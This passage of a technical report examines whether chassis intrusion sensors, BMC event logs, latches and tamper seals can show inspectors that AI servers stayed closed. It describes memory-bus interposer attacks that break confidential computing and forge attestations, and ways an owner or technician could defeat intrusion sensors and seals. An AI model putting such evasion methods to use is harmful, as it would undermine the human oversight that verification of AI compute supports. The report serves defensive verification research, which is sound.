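# Chassis intrusion sensors and management-controller logs as evidence that AI servers stayed closed

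## Why it matters whether an AI server has been opened

A chassis intrusion sensor is a switch inside a computer that changes state when someone opens the case. Most rack servers, the flat machines stacked in data centre cabinets, can detect and record an opened cover this way. Owners use the feature to find out whether someone has been inside a machine without permission. It may also be useful for regulating AI. If governments or treaty partners place rules on servers with AI chips, an outsider will have to verify that owners follow them. Many technical verification methods assume that the chips, memory and firmware (the low-level software stored on the hardware) are still the ones the inspector approved, and an opened cover puts that assumption in doubt.

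### The server and its management controller

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a fair example of an AI server. It holds eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. According to NVIDIA's user guide, the hardware consists of a motherboard tray and a GPU tray, with power supplies and panels around them. The host is the processors, memory and operating system that run the server's workloads.

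The motherboard also holds a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which monitors and controls the server independently of the host's operating system. *Lights Out* (2026), by the security researcher HD Moore, describes it as "an always-on server attached to your server". It has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. It starts when the server is connected to mains power, before the host has run any software, and keeps running after the host shuts down, until the mains power is cut. According to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, the BMC in the DGX B300 reads voltages, temperatures and fan speeds, switches the host on and off, updates firmware and gives administrators a remote screen and keyboard.

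Owners access a BMC through two standard interfaces. The older one is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), under which the BMC stores hardware events in a system event log. The newer one is Redfish, a web-based standard from the industry body DMTF. On the DGX B300, both give access to the same log. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists a web address where a logged-in user can fetch the log's entries, 75 at a time.

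The owner normally learns of an opened cover from one line in a log that also records failed fans and overheated memory. cryptolabsza's *IPMI Monitor*, a third-party reference, lists a log category for chassis intrusion and enclosure events on an earlier NVIDIA machine, the DGX A100. This is weak evidence, because a category in a log format does not show that a given machine has a working intrusion switch.

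### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper evidence is a trace that lets someone discover afterwards that a person opened a device, such as the button on a jam jar lid that pops up once the vacuum is gone. It does not prevent the opening. Tamper resistance makes a device harder to open, as the walls of a safe do. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to tampering, such as a cash box staining its banknotes with ink when a thief forces it.

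*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines these terms more precisely for AI hardware. Tamper-resistant measures make tampering too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. Tamper-evident measures let an inspector notice an attack "quickly and cheaply". The paper's example of a response to tampering is deleting cryptographic keys when an enclosure opens.

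An ordinary server cover does very little to keep people out, because technicians have to get inside to replace parts that fail. The intrusion sensor adds evidence that the cover was opened. O'Gara and colleagues' definition of tamper evidence includes an inspector, so if the owner can delete a log entry before the inspector arrives, the entry is tamper evidence only for the owner.

### What an opening makes possible

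The plainest thing to do inside a server is to take the chips out. An inspector who counts machines in a rack will not notice an empty GPU tray in one of them. The incentive is real enough: CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, recounts a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. (Chips can also leave inside a closed server, and a cover switch has nothing to contribute there.)

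Swapping parts is a subtler form of tampering. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker who never breaches the AI chip itself may still find weaknesses in its connections to other components, and may take the system apart and reassemble it in another configuration. They suggest that components could compare identifiers and not operate in unfamiliar combinations. Without such a check, a substituted part may receive little scrutiny. Moore describes an internal management bus on which a counterfeit card or a second-hand riser (a board that carries expansion cards) can communicate with the BMC without any check of its identity.

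Firmware chips are a third target, and someone with the cover off can reach them directly. A change to the BMC's own storage chip survives most cleaning, because reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks leaves that chip as it was. Moore cites iLOBleed, malicious BMC firmware that researchers found on Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers in 2021, which faked its own upgrades and stayed in place. Firmware chips are also the most awkward target for a closed-cover record, because the BMC's firmware writes the log. A person who alters that firmware during an opening may also be altering the record of the opening.

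That leaves the memory bus, the electrical connections between the processor and its memory modules. A probe on this bus can observe or disturb data in transit. Research from 2025 and 2026 has considerably changed the understanding of this risk.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing hardware keeps a program's data encrypted in memory while the program runs, so that even the company hosting the server should be unable to read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel sells the technology as SGX and TDX, AMD sells it as SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA has a version for GPUs. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the device and the software it is running. Many proposals for verifying AI workloads build on attestation because it would let an outsider check a machine remotely.

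Three teams have broken this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham announced the Battering RAM attack in September 2025. The TEE.fail attack followed a month later, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed the most recent attack in September 2026.

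| Attack | Hardware cost | Access needed | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven) | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Secrecy of protected data on Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (Chuang and colleagues) | Under $1,000 | Access to a memory slot, plus control of the host's operating system | Intel attestation keys; keys inside AMD protected machines; applications that rely on NVIDIA attestation |
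| DDRop (De Meulemeester and colleagues) | $159 in parts | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software | Memory protection on current Intel and AMD servers; Intel TDX attestation |

These costs matter because defenders of TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed laboratory conditions. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a comparable set-up, but they built theirs from second-hand equipment with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacks now take little time, too. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) relays an account that TEE.fail takes three minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that someone can install their board in minutes and that the rest of the attack then runs in software.

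According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is also the first attack of its type that can change the contents of current DDR5 memory, whereas TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic. DDRop could read another customer's protected memory only in TDX's default mode, but it could forge an attestation in the stricter mode too. Whoever controlled the machine could therefore run any software on it and still obtain a valid signed report describing it as a trusted machine.

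For an inspector, the forged attestations are worse than the stolen data. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads without TEE protection, and they could present another computer's attestation as their own. With one extracted Intel key, they could sign false reports for any processor. When opening one server yields a key that is useful across a fleet, the record of closed covers has to be complete for every machine, not just good on average. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that even states cannot tamper physically at scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. That seems right for work an attacker must repeat on every chip, but it is much less reassuring for an attack that requires opening only one server.

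A fix for these attacks is not close. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) can change the memory encryption of existing processors. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says that it does not undertake to defend against physical attacks of this type. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A primer on AMD's technology, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), defends this position by arguing that the security model always trusted whoever physically hosts the machine, so the attacks confirm that its limits were set correctly. Schneier counters that physical access is exactly the threat these enclaves exist to resist. De Meulemeester and colleagues likewise note that confidential computing promises protection even from the cloud provider.

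Whichever side of that dispute is right, the cryptographic guarantee now depends on nobody having physically accessed the memory slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that these attacks are impossible without physical access to the machine. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM can run "without leaving any trace", so the best chance of catching it is when someone opens the server to install the board. A working intrusion sensor could register that on a server already in place, but it could not detect a board planted before delivery, a route that De Meulemeester and colleagues also list.

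### Three adversaries

The value of a record showing that a server's cover stayed closed depends on who might want to falsify it. Three kinds of party matter, and they differ in what they can access.

An outsider with only network access cannot lift a server's cover or fit an interposer, but may be able to log in to the BMC or exploit a flaw in it, and so change or erase the record. Many BMCs can be reached from the public internet. Moore's 2026 scan found 83,659 of them among the 126,151 hosts that answered. Outsiders acting alone threaten the record more than the hardware, but they could also hide tampering by someone on site.

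A technician acting alone has a badge, tools and a reason to be in the room. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors first among those who could install their board. A lone technician is working against the owner's wishes and has to get past the owner's cameras, access lists and alerts. One who also has a BMC password is harder to catch, but someone else in the organisation can still compare the log with the maintenance schedule.

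The owner, meaning the organisation that runs the server, can openly do everything the other two can. The owner employs the technicians, sets the BMC passwords, runs the network that carries the alerts and decides when a machine is due for repair. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's software, which an owner has by default. Ansari calls this threat model qualitatively different from that of software-based governance because the adversary possesses the device. Owners also differ in resources, from a company avoiding a reporting duty to a state with a semiconductor laboratory, and CNAS cautions that commercial hardware protections are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

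A criminal case suggests how much effort people may put into deceiving inspectors. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges over AI servers that the defendants allegedly diverted to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to Fox News, the indictment alleges that they set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, and moved serial-number stickers onto replicas before a Department of Commerce inspection. If the allegations are true, a perfect intrusion log would not have helped those inspectors much, because they were looking at replicas.

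### A sensor built for the owner

Manufacturers designed intrusion sensors to inform the server's owner. The alert goes to the owner's console, and the log is stored in the owner's BMC. NVIDIA's instructions for the DGX B300 describe a menu where users can view event logs and, where applicable, download and erase them. This isn't a defect in ordinary use. An owner who suspects a technician wants the sensor to work, has every reason to keep the entries, and may need to clear a log that is full of old fan failures. In governance, however, an inspector would rely on the same equipment for information about the owner.

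Suppose that a share *m* of openings leaves no entry in the log the inspector reads, either because the sensor missed them or because someone removed the entry. A server that stayed closed will nearly always have a clean log, and an opened one will have a clean log with probability *m*. A clean log is therefore about 1/*m* times as likely from a closed server as from an opened one. If *m* is 0.02, a figure chosen only for illustration, the ratio is 50 and a clean log is strong evidence that the server stayed closed. If the owner can erase any entry at will, *m* and the ratio both approach 1, and the inspector learns nothing from a clean log.

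A log entry that records an opening is more believable than a log that shows none, since owners have little motive to invent one. But in a busy data centre, legitimate repairs such as replacing failed memory modules will often produce these entries, and the entry does not show whether a new module has an interposer under it.

Confidential computing faces a similar problem. An attestation certifies what code is running, but gives no evidence about where the processor is or whether anyone is protecting it from physical attack. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying the attestation to a second signed statement, rooted in the data-centre provider, that the machine belongs to that provider's cloud. The paper treats the provider as a disinterested third party, reasoning that it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with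 its own chassis. That assumption is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, but an inspector checking the cloud company's own AI servers cannot rely on it, because the provider is then the party that may have something to hide.

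## The switch, the latch and the battery

An opened server can have no record of the opening in its log, either because the owner deleted entries or because the sensor missed it. How often the sensor misses an opening depends on the wiring, whether the server has power at the time, where the intruder goes in, and whether the server has a working switch.

### From the cover to a status

Most intrusion sensors in servers are small mechanical switches. The closed cover presses on a lever or plunger, which springs back when someone lifts the cover. Two wires run from the switch to the motherboard, one to electrical ground and the other to an input pin on the BMC.

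The *Intrusion Detection Guide* (2026), an unofficial tutorial for the open-source BMC firmware OpenBMC, gives typical electrical values. Inside the BMC chip, a resistor of about 40,000 ohms connects the pin to a 3.3-volt supply. While the cover is on, the switch connects the pin to ground and holds it near 0 volts. When the cover comes off, the switch breaks that connection and the resistor pulls the pin up to 3.3 volts, which the firmware reads as a change from 0 to 1.

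The firmware detects an opening only from the voltage on a chosen pin. Ren, in *convert sysfs gpio usage to libgpiod*, tested OpenBMC's intrusion sensor after a software change by simulating an opening with a pin that normally reports whether a fan is present. The firmware registers an opening whenever that voltage rises, whatever the cause, and treats the cover as closed if anything holds the voltage steady.

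A small program turns the reading into a status. OpenBMC's *ChassisIntrusionSensor.cpp* (2018) contains three versions of it, for different motherboards. Two of them check once a second, one by reading a register in the host's chipset and the other by reading a status file that a driver provides. The third, for switches wired straight to a BMC pin, reads the pin only when its voltage changes. Each version compares the reading with its stored status and, only if they differ, changes the status from "Normal" to "HardwareIntrusion" and sends an event for the log.

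The version for directly wired switches can leave no log entry for an opening that began while the server was unplugged. Its stored status starts as "Normal", and it does not read the pin until the voltage changes. If the cover is already off when the BMC starts, the voltage is steady and the status stays "Normal". Putting the cover back on changes the voltage, but the new reading is also "Normal", so the program reports no change. The program can also stop monitoring the switch after an error, because if the wait for a voltage change fails, it logs the error and does not start waiting again.

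The once-a-second versions avoid the start-up problem because they take a reading whether or not anything has changed. One of them can also catch very short openings. According to Ly's *intrusionsensor*, the AST2600, a BMC chip made by Aspeed, has its own intrusion bit, which software must clear after each reading. If someone lifts and replaces the cover between two readings, the bit should still be set.

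Switches also flicker, because metal contacts bounce and loose covers rattle. The usual remedy is to ignore any change shorter than some minimum time. The *Intrusion Detection Guide* gives five seconds as OpenBMC's default, but the project's code has no such filter. The only five-second interval in the code is the delay before retrying a failed reading. On a directly wired pin, the program will miss some flickers because the voltage has returned to normal by the time it reads the pin, and it will record the rest as openings. For an inspector, recording false openings is better than missing real ones, though five seconds is not long enough to do much inside a server.

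### Broken wires and short circuits

A "normally closed" switch conducts electricity in its resting state, which here means while the cover is on. The *Intrusion Detection Guide* recommends this type because a failed connection triggers a false alarm, which someone will probably investigate. If a wire snaps or a connector works loose, the pin loses its path to ground and rises to 3.3 volts, just as it does when the cover comes off.

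A normally-open switch conducts only when the cover is off. A resistor holds the input pin at 0 volts while the cover is on, and removing the cover connects the pin to the supply. If a wire breaks, the pin stays at 0 volts even when the cover is off, and the sensor keeps reporting a closed cover.

A short circuit has the reverse effect. If the two wires of a normally-closed switch touch, current flows between them whether or not the switch is pressed, and the pin stays at ground.

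| Condition | Reading with a normally-closed switch | Reading with a normally-open switch |
|---|---|---|
| Cover on, wiring sound | Closed | Closed |
| Cover off, wiring sound | Opened | Opened |
| Broken wire or loose connector | Opened | Closed |
| Short circuit between the wires | Closed | Opened |

The normally-closed switch is clearly the better choice for accidental faults, since corrosion and vibration tend to break connections more often than they create them. Its advantage is smaller against a deliberate intruder, because joining two wires takes about as much skill as cutting one, and the intruder will choose whichever keeps the reading at "closed".

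Burglar alarms address this with a resistor at the far end of the cable, beside the switch. With a second 40,000-ohm resistor there, the pin would be at about 1.65 volts when the cover is closed, 3.3 volts when the cover is open or a wire is broken, and 0 volts when the cable is shorted. The monitoring device could then distinguish a closed cover from a bridged cable, but it still could not detect a bridge across the switch's own terminals. OpenBMC's program for directly wired switches could not use the extra resistor because it reads the pin only as 0 or 1.

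### Openings while the server has no power

Unplugging the server cuts the standby power that the BMC runs on, so no program can read the pin. This is a serious gap given the memory attacks described earlier. Memory modules are not generally made to be changed in a running server, so an attacker fitting an interposer under one will want the machine off, and a careful attacker will unplug it before reaching inside.

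The remedy is a latch, a circuit that records an opening and keeps the record until the BMC can read it. In the *Intrusion Detection Guide*'s design, the latch consists of two logic gates, each with its output connected to an input of the other. The pair holds one of two states as long as it has power. Lifting the cover puts the latch into its "set" state, and closing the cover does not change it back. The latch runs on standby power when the server is plugged in and on a coin cell, a flat 3-volt battery on the motherboard, when the server is unplugged.

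A common coin cell stores only about 220 milliampere-hours, so a latch that draws 5 microamperes could run on it for 44,000 hours, or roughly five years. The 40,000-ohm resistor from the live circuit would empty the cell in about four months, because it draws 75 microamperes at 3 volts when the cover is on. The guide's latch has 10-million-ohm resistors instead.

When the BMC starts, it reads the latch. If the latch is set, the BMC logs a tampering event and then sends a reset signal lasting about 10 milliseconds. If someone opened the cover during the reset, the reset would erase the evidence, so the BMC reads the latch again before ending the signal. If the latch is still set, the cover is open at that moment, and the BMC records a live intrusion.

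Even a perfect latch records only whether the chassis has been opened since the last reset, not when, how often or for how long. If a technician opens a server on arrival, before plugging it in, the latch will be in the same state whether or not someone also opened it in transit. To find out whether the server was opened in transit, an inspector has to arrange for the BMC to read the latch before any authorised work begins.

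The guide presents its schematic as a teaching aid, and its author tested the software in an emulator with simulated pins. But some products do have latches. *Hardware Management (Monitoring and Reporting)*, from the manual of an older server, describes one in a Winbond monitoring chip. The management controller clears the latch and writes the event to the system event log, and the host displays a message the next time it starts. If the controller works in that order, a power cut after it clears the latch but before it writes the log entry would lose the event, so writing the entry first would be safer.

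Chassis intrusion switches behave differently from product to product. On the 8300, a network appliance, opening the chassis trips the switch even if the power is off, according to Netgate's *Re-arm the Chassis Intrusion Switch*. The fans then run faster than usual until someone re-arms the sensor, so the opening leaves an audible sign as well as a recorded one.

Oracle's documentation for the Sun Server X2-4, an older machine, describes nearly the opposite. The sensor reports an opening only while the mains cables are connected. If someone lifts the cover of a running server, the host shuts down at once without closing its programs properly, and it will not start again until the cover is back in place. Customers using the machine would certainly notice this. But Oracle describes the sensor as an alert for an improper service action, and the proper way to service the machine is to disconnect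 its cables first. A technician or intruder who does so leaves no trace in the sensor. Oracle recommends the feature particularly for servers in remote or uncontrolled places, where an intruder would have the most time to unplug the machine first.

### Noticing that someone removed the battery

A latch keeps its state only while it has power, and the coin cell that supplies it is inside the server. Someone who has opened an unplugged server can erase the latch's record of the opening by removing the cell. When power returns, the latch may settle in either state. A cell that runs flat has the same effect. So a "not set" reading is good evidence only if something else shows that the cell was present and working throughout.

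While the server is plugged in, the BMC can monitor the cell with a comparator, a component that compares two voltages and outputs a 0 or a 1. The *Intrusion Detection Guide* includes such a circuit, but with the values it gives, a new cell would register as missing. The circuit reduces the cell's voltage to a third and compares the result with a 1-volt reference, which puts a healthy 3-volt cell exactly on the threshold, and an additional resistor then lowers the result to about 0.94 volts. A designer could fix this by choosing other values, but the comparator would still need standby power, so it could not detect a removal while the server is unplugged.

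For that case the guide proposes a rotating random token, stored in a small memory that depends on the coin cell whenever the mains is off:

1. The BMC writes 16 random bytes, the token, into the battery-backed memory, along with a 4-byte checksum.
2. It uses a secret key to compute a fingerprint of the token and saves the fingerprint in a file on its ordinary storage, which needs no battery.
3. At the next start it reads the token, verifies the checksum and computes the fingerprint again. If the memory is blank or the fingerprints differ, it logs that the battery was removed.
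4. It then writes a new token and a new fingerprint. It repeats this every 15 minutes while running, and once more at an orderly shutdown.

The token has to be random because an intruder who knew a fixed value could write it back after replacing the battery. It also has to change because the intruder might have copied an earlier token. Once the BMC writes a new token, the saved fingerprint no longer matches the old copy, so restoring that copy triggers the alarm.

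An intruder who can restore both an old token and the matching fingerprint file can still defeat the scheme once, and one who can read the memory and compute fingerprints can defeat it altogether. The guide places the second intruder outside its scope. This is a large exclusion for AI governance, because the secret key is stored on the BMC, which the owner controls. The token is useful against a technician or courier without firmware access, but gives an inspector little protection against the owner. The scheme can also raise false alarms, for example if the power fails after the BMC writes a new token but before it saves the new fingerprint.

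### Openings that do not involve the cover

A cover switch detects the movement of only one panel, but most servers have several ways in. Drives usually slide out of bays at the front, and power supplies often come out at the back. Expansion cards sit behind the rear panel, sometimes in modules that technicians can remove separately. Someone could also cut through the sheet metal without triggering the switch, but this would leave visible damage.

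The IPMI standard's physical security sensor type has separate codes for general chassis intrusion and for intrusions into the drive bay, the expansion card area, the processor area and the fan area. It also has a code for a disconnected network cable, which the standard calls a lost "LAN leash". A code is useful only if the manufacturer fits a switch that can trigger it. The physical security section of Intel's *System Event Log Troubleshooting Guide for EPSD Platforms* lists two events for a family of Intel server boards: general chassis intrusion and the lost network cable. On those boards, a drive bay could be opened without producing a physical security event of its own.

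AI servers are more modular than ordinary ones. The DGX H100 and H200 have separate motherboard and GPU trays, like the DGX B300, and their NVIDIA user guide also lists rear-panel modules. NVIDIA's service manual for the DGX B200 (2025) describes how technicians release the motherboard and pull it out of the chassis. A switch under a fixed top panel would not register this, because the panel does not move. A switch on the motherboard tray's own lid might not register the lid being opened after the tray is removed, because the tray no longer has power. Only a latch on the tray could record that opening.

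The problem is larger in rack-scale systems. A DGX GB200 rack contains 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, each a separate enclosure with two processors and four GPUs. NVIDIA lists another nine trays for the switches that connect the GPUs, so an inspector would need 27 closed-cover records for one rack. The trays draw power from a shared metal bar at the back, and *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), an NVIDIA engineer's talk on the design, mentions rear cables that connect automatically when a tray slides in. Anyone lifting the lid of a compute tray would presumably have to slide the tray out first, which would cut its power. If that is right, a live sensor would miss almost every opening that matters, and a latch would be essential.

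When someone slides a tray out, its BMC stops responding. Anyone monitoring the rack from outside would see the interruption and could ask for an explanation, but could not tell from the interruption alone whether someone had opened the tray or only moved it.

Routes that avoid the cover don't all reach the same parts. Pulling a drive gives access to stored data, but not to the memory slots where an interposer would go. So the inspector first has to decide which components matter, then work out which panels or trays someone must move to reach them. For memory attacks, there may be only a few such panels or trays.

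### Sensors that are absent or switched off

Many servers have a connector for an intrusion switch but no working sensor attached to it. Asus ships its KNPA-U16 server board with a jumper, a small removable metal bridge, across the two intrusion pins to disable the function. The jumper has the same electrical effect as the short circuit in the table of wiring faults, so the board registers the cover as closed until someone removes the jumper and connects a switch.

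The hosting company EUserv leaves its switches disconnected, which produces the opposite reading. According to EUserv's *Why do I get intrusion warnings?*, its servers' motherboards always register an open contact, so customers may see intrusion warnings. The company advises them to set their software to ignore the warnings. Neither arrangement shows an inspector whether the chassis was opened, but EUserv's at least makes it obvious that the sensor is not working.

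A server with no intrusion sensor can look like a closed one. When a user asks for the chassis status over IPMI, OpenBMC's *chassishandler* looks for every intrusion sensor on the machine and combines the results. If it cannot read a status from any of them, it reports intrusion as inactive. Software that collects this answer from thousands of servers would group machines without sensors with machines whose covers are closed.

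The feature also varies between servers from the same manufacturer. Dell's *Intrusion Information*, a help page for its server management software, says that some systems issue no alerts for an opened cover or a removed front bezel, and that the feature is unavailable on the PowerEdge MX740c and MX840c. Nobody seems to have published how many servers in use have a working sensor.

NVIDIA does not appear to have stated publicly whether its current DGX and NVL72 systems can detect an opened cover. The older DGX A100 may be able to, since cryptolabsza lists a chassis intrusion log category for it. HGX is a GPU board that other companies build into their own servers, so detection depends on each company's chassis.

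Better evidence comes from device trees, which are files that describe a board's wiring to the Linux system running on the BMC and often name each input pin. Engineers submit them to the Linux project as patches, and the titles of patches for BMC boards begin with "ARM", the name of the processor family.

John Wang (2020), in *ARM*, edited the device tree of an ordinary server, ByteDance's G220A, and renamed an input "CHASSIS_INTRUSION" to make its purpose clearer. No such name appears among the main signals of four more recent AI systems. Thai (2025), in *ARM*, described NVIDIA's GB200 NVL, and Huang (2026), in *ARM*, described its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL. Lai (2024), in *ARM*, and Leo Wang (2025), in *ARM*, described two of Meta's compute trays, Catalina and Clemente, which share many signal names with NVIDIA's design.

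| System | Source | Related signals or sensors | Cover input among the main signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance G220A | John Wang | Battery voltage | Yes |
| Meta Catalina | Lai | Battery detection, loss of mains power | No |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL | Thai | Coolant leaks, fan presence, power button | No |
| Meta Clemente | Leo Wang | Coolant leaks, battery detection, loss of mains power | No |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL | Huang | Coolant leaks, power button | No |

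The trays could still have an intrusion switch. All four use the AST2600, whose built-in intrusion bit may not need a named pin, and a switch could also connect to another controller on the tray. But it would be odd to name the inputs for leaks, fans and buttons and leave out a cover switch that the BMC was meant to use, so the designers most likely did not include one.

Prioritizing leak detection over intrusion detection makes sense from an owner's point of view. Leaking coolant can destroy expensive hardware, and NVIDIA's DGX GB200 user guide has a separate section on leak detection (NVIDIA, 2025). The Vera Rubin device tree also names an output that appears to be for testing the leak sensor. An opened tray in a guarded building worries the owner much less, because the owner probably sent the technician who opened it.

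Adding a switch should not be difficult to engineer. In 2024, NVIDIA contributed its GB200 NVL72 rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Norton describes a common chassis design for trays of this type. If governments or large customers asked for a cover switch with a latch, a change to the shared design could reach many manufacturers at once, but it would not change the trays already installed.

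### False alarms

Working sensors also report openings that never happened. Oracle names two causes on the X2-4: a misaligned switch and an improperly seated cover. Intel's guide adds a third, an unconnected sensor, which produces the same log code as an opened chassis.

Firmware settings can also cause errors. If a server reports an intrusion while its cover is visibly closed, the *Intrusion Detection Guide* recommends first checking whether the software has the switch's polarity reversed. A sensor with reversed polarity would also report "closed" when the cover was off. A wiring mistake in the latch circuit can produce a tampering event at every start.

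Harmless causes are common, and Intel's troubleshooting steps reflect this. Intel tells administrators to check first that the switch is connected correctly, then that it makes proper contact when the chassis is closed, and to conclude that someone has opened the chassis only if both are in order. This is sensible for a company maintaining its own machines, but in an inspection it lets the owner blame the switch for any log entry that suggests the chassis was opened. That explanation is hard to disprove months later if a technician has since adjusted the cover.

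False alarms are a bigger problem in large data centres. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre has 10,000 servers and each one produces a false alarm every five years. The staff would see about 38 false alarms a week, and people who have dismissed dozens of alarms in a month may well dismiss a real intrusion too.

Manufacturers use the switch for maintenance as well as security, which is part of the difficulty. Lenovo's *Intrusion switch replacement* describes the switch in one of its servers as informing the user that the cover is not properly installed or closed. For that purpose, an alert about a badly seated cover is correct and useful to the owner. The instructions also treat the switch as an ordinary replaceable part, so a technician can legitimately remove it, and an inspector cannot assume that the server has the same switch it had last year.

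### Deliberately defeating the sensor

An intruder who knows about the sensor can try to stop it from triggering. The crudest method is to hold the switch in its closed position while removing the cover, which takes a steady hand and knowledge of the particular model but hardly any electronics. The difficulty depends on the mechanical design, mainly on whether someone can reach the switch before the cover has moved far enough to release it. An owner with thousands of identical servers has a large advantage because they can practise on one that no inspector will ever examine.

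Bridging the wires requires basic electrical skill and, in most designs, access to the inside of the server. That first opening may leave a log entry, but an authorised repair would explain it. Later openings leave no entry, as with the jumper on the Asus board. An inspector can detect the bridge by asking someone to open the cover and checking that the log records an event. A sensor that has never passed this test should not count as evidence, and one that passed it two years ago may have been bridged since.

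Someone can tamper with a server without opening its cover. Pulling out a drive takes no skill, while cutting through a panel and hiding the damage takes metalworking tools and time. Electronics cannot help much in detecting a hole in a panel that has no switch, so someone has to inspect the enclosure.

Removing all power is the easiest method on a machine like Oracle's, where pulling out the cables is enough. An intruder must also remove the coin cell to defeat a latch, and must forge the contents of the battery-backed memory to defeat a rotating token. The forgery requires detailed knowledge of the BMC's firmware. Each added layer excludes some technicians, but not an owner who controls the firmware and can take as long as necessary.

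A clean log is weaker evidence when an intruder can choose how to open the chassis. Suppose the sensor catches 98 percent of openings through the top cover but none through a removable tray, and both lead to the memory slots. If a careless technician always uses the top cover, the chance *m* that the sensor misses an opening is 0.02, and a clean log is strong evidence. An intruder who knows about the tray would use it instead, so *m* is 1 and the log is worthless. An inspector therefore needs the value of *m* for the least protected route to the component in question.

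There is little data for estimating that figure. Manufacturers do not seem to publish tests of their cover switches against deliberate tampering, and independent tests on server enclosures are hard to find. The skill levels given here are judgements based on how the circuits work. An inspector who needed a number for *m* would have to give a skilled team a few servers of the exact model to open and count how many openings went unrecorded.

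## Seals and serial-number labels on server covers

A seal is a label, wire or bolt fixed across a joint so that opening the joint damages the seal. Unlike a cover switch, it does not depend on power, wiring or firmware. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) defines a seal as a device or material that leaves behind evidence of unauthorised entry.

A seal does not have to be strong, because the next inspector will see if an intruder has ripped it off. To defeat a seal, the intruder has to get past it and then restore it or replace it with a copy so well that the inspector notices nothing.

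### How a seal produces evidence

The usual seal for a server is an adhesive label across the joint between the cover and the chassis. Its adhesive holds the metal more firmly than the label's own layers hold together, so peeling splits the label and often leaves a word such as "VOID" on the surface. Many labels also have small cuts that make them tear, and most have a printed number. For an outside inspector, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

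1. The inspector checks that the server is the right one and is still in its approved state. A seal on a server that someone has already altered protects the alteration.
2. The inspector cleans the surfaces and puts a seal across every joint that leads to the components in question.
3. The inspector writes down each seal's number, its position, the date and the server's identity, takes close-up photographs, and keeps this record away from the owner.
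4. On a later visit, the inspector finds each seal, compares its number and appearance with the record, and looks for raised edges, residue and tears.
5. If anything differs, the inspector asks for an explanation and may have the server opened and examined.

The serial number is meant to stop an intruder from replacing a broken seal with a new one from the same roll. The number alone is not enough, because an intruder can print the right number on a counterfeit. Johnston and Warner's list of attacks includes putting on a different kind of seal with the correct original number, which would fool only an inspector who checks just the number. Close-up photographs of the original seal help because a copy must also match its exact position, wrinkles and scratches.

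Johnston and Warner argue that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", meaning everything people do with it from manufacture to disposal. Many of the weak points are far from the server. Someone with access to the spare seals can replace a broken one, discarded seals can supply parts for counterfeits, and someone who can edit the list of serial numbers does not need to copy the original number onto a new seal.

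Repairs are the hardest part of the procedure. If a data centre has 10,000 servers and technicians open each one every two years on average, they will break seals on about 14 servers a day. Either an inspector has to live nearby, or the owner's staff have to apply the new seals. If the staff do it, the inspector can issue numbered seals, require the broken ones back and check that the totals agree. This would catch careless record-keeping, but the inspector would still have to rely on the owner's account of what happened while the cover was off.

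### Seals on commercial equipment and FIPS 140-3

The most familiar seals on commercial servers are warranty labels, which manufacturers place over a screw or cover joint to find out whether a customer has opened the machine. The labels are often unnumbered, and usually nobody checks them until the machine comes back for repair, so they are little evidence that a server stayed closed during a particular period.

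Network appliances such as firewalls and routers have more formal seals, largely because of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. These modules are products or components that encrypt data and hold keys. The standard takes its detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and has four security levels. The first requires little more than production-grade parts for physical protection.

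The second level adds tamper evidence. The module needs an opaque coating or enclosure that shows damage if someone tries to get through it. If the module has a removable cover or a door, the manufacturer must protect it with tamper-evident seals or a pick-resistant lock. The module does not have to react to being opened until the third level, where opening a cover must make it erase its unprotected keys.

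Manufacturers of firewalls and routers often meet the second level with a kit of labels and opaque shields that the customer fits. A public document called the security policy shows where the labels go and how to inspect them. A certificate therefore covers a design with its seals properly in place, and provides no evidence about whether anyone has since opened a particular unit. It also assumes that the customer wants to know whether the unit has been opened. In an AI server, the certified module may be a single chip or card, in which case its certificate would not apply to the server's cover.

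### Tests at Los Alamos and Argonne

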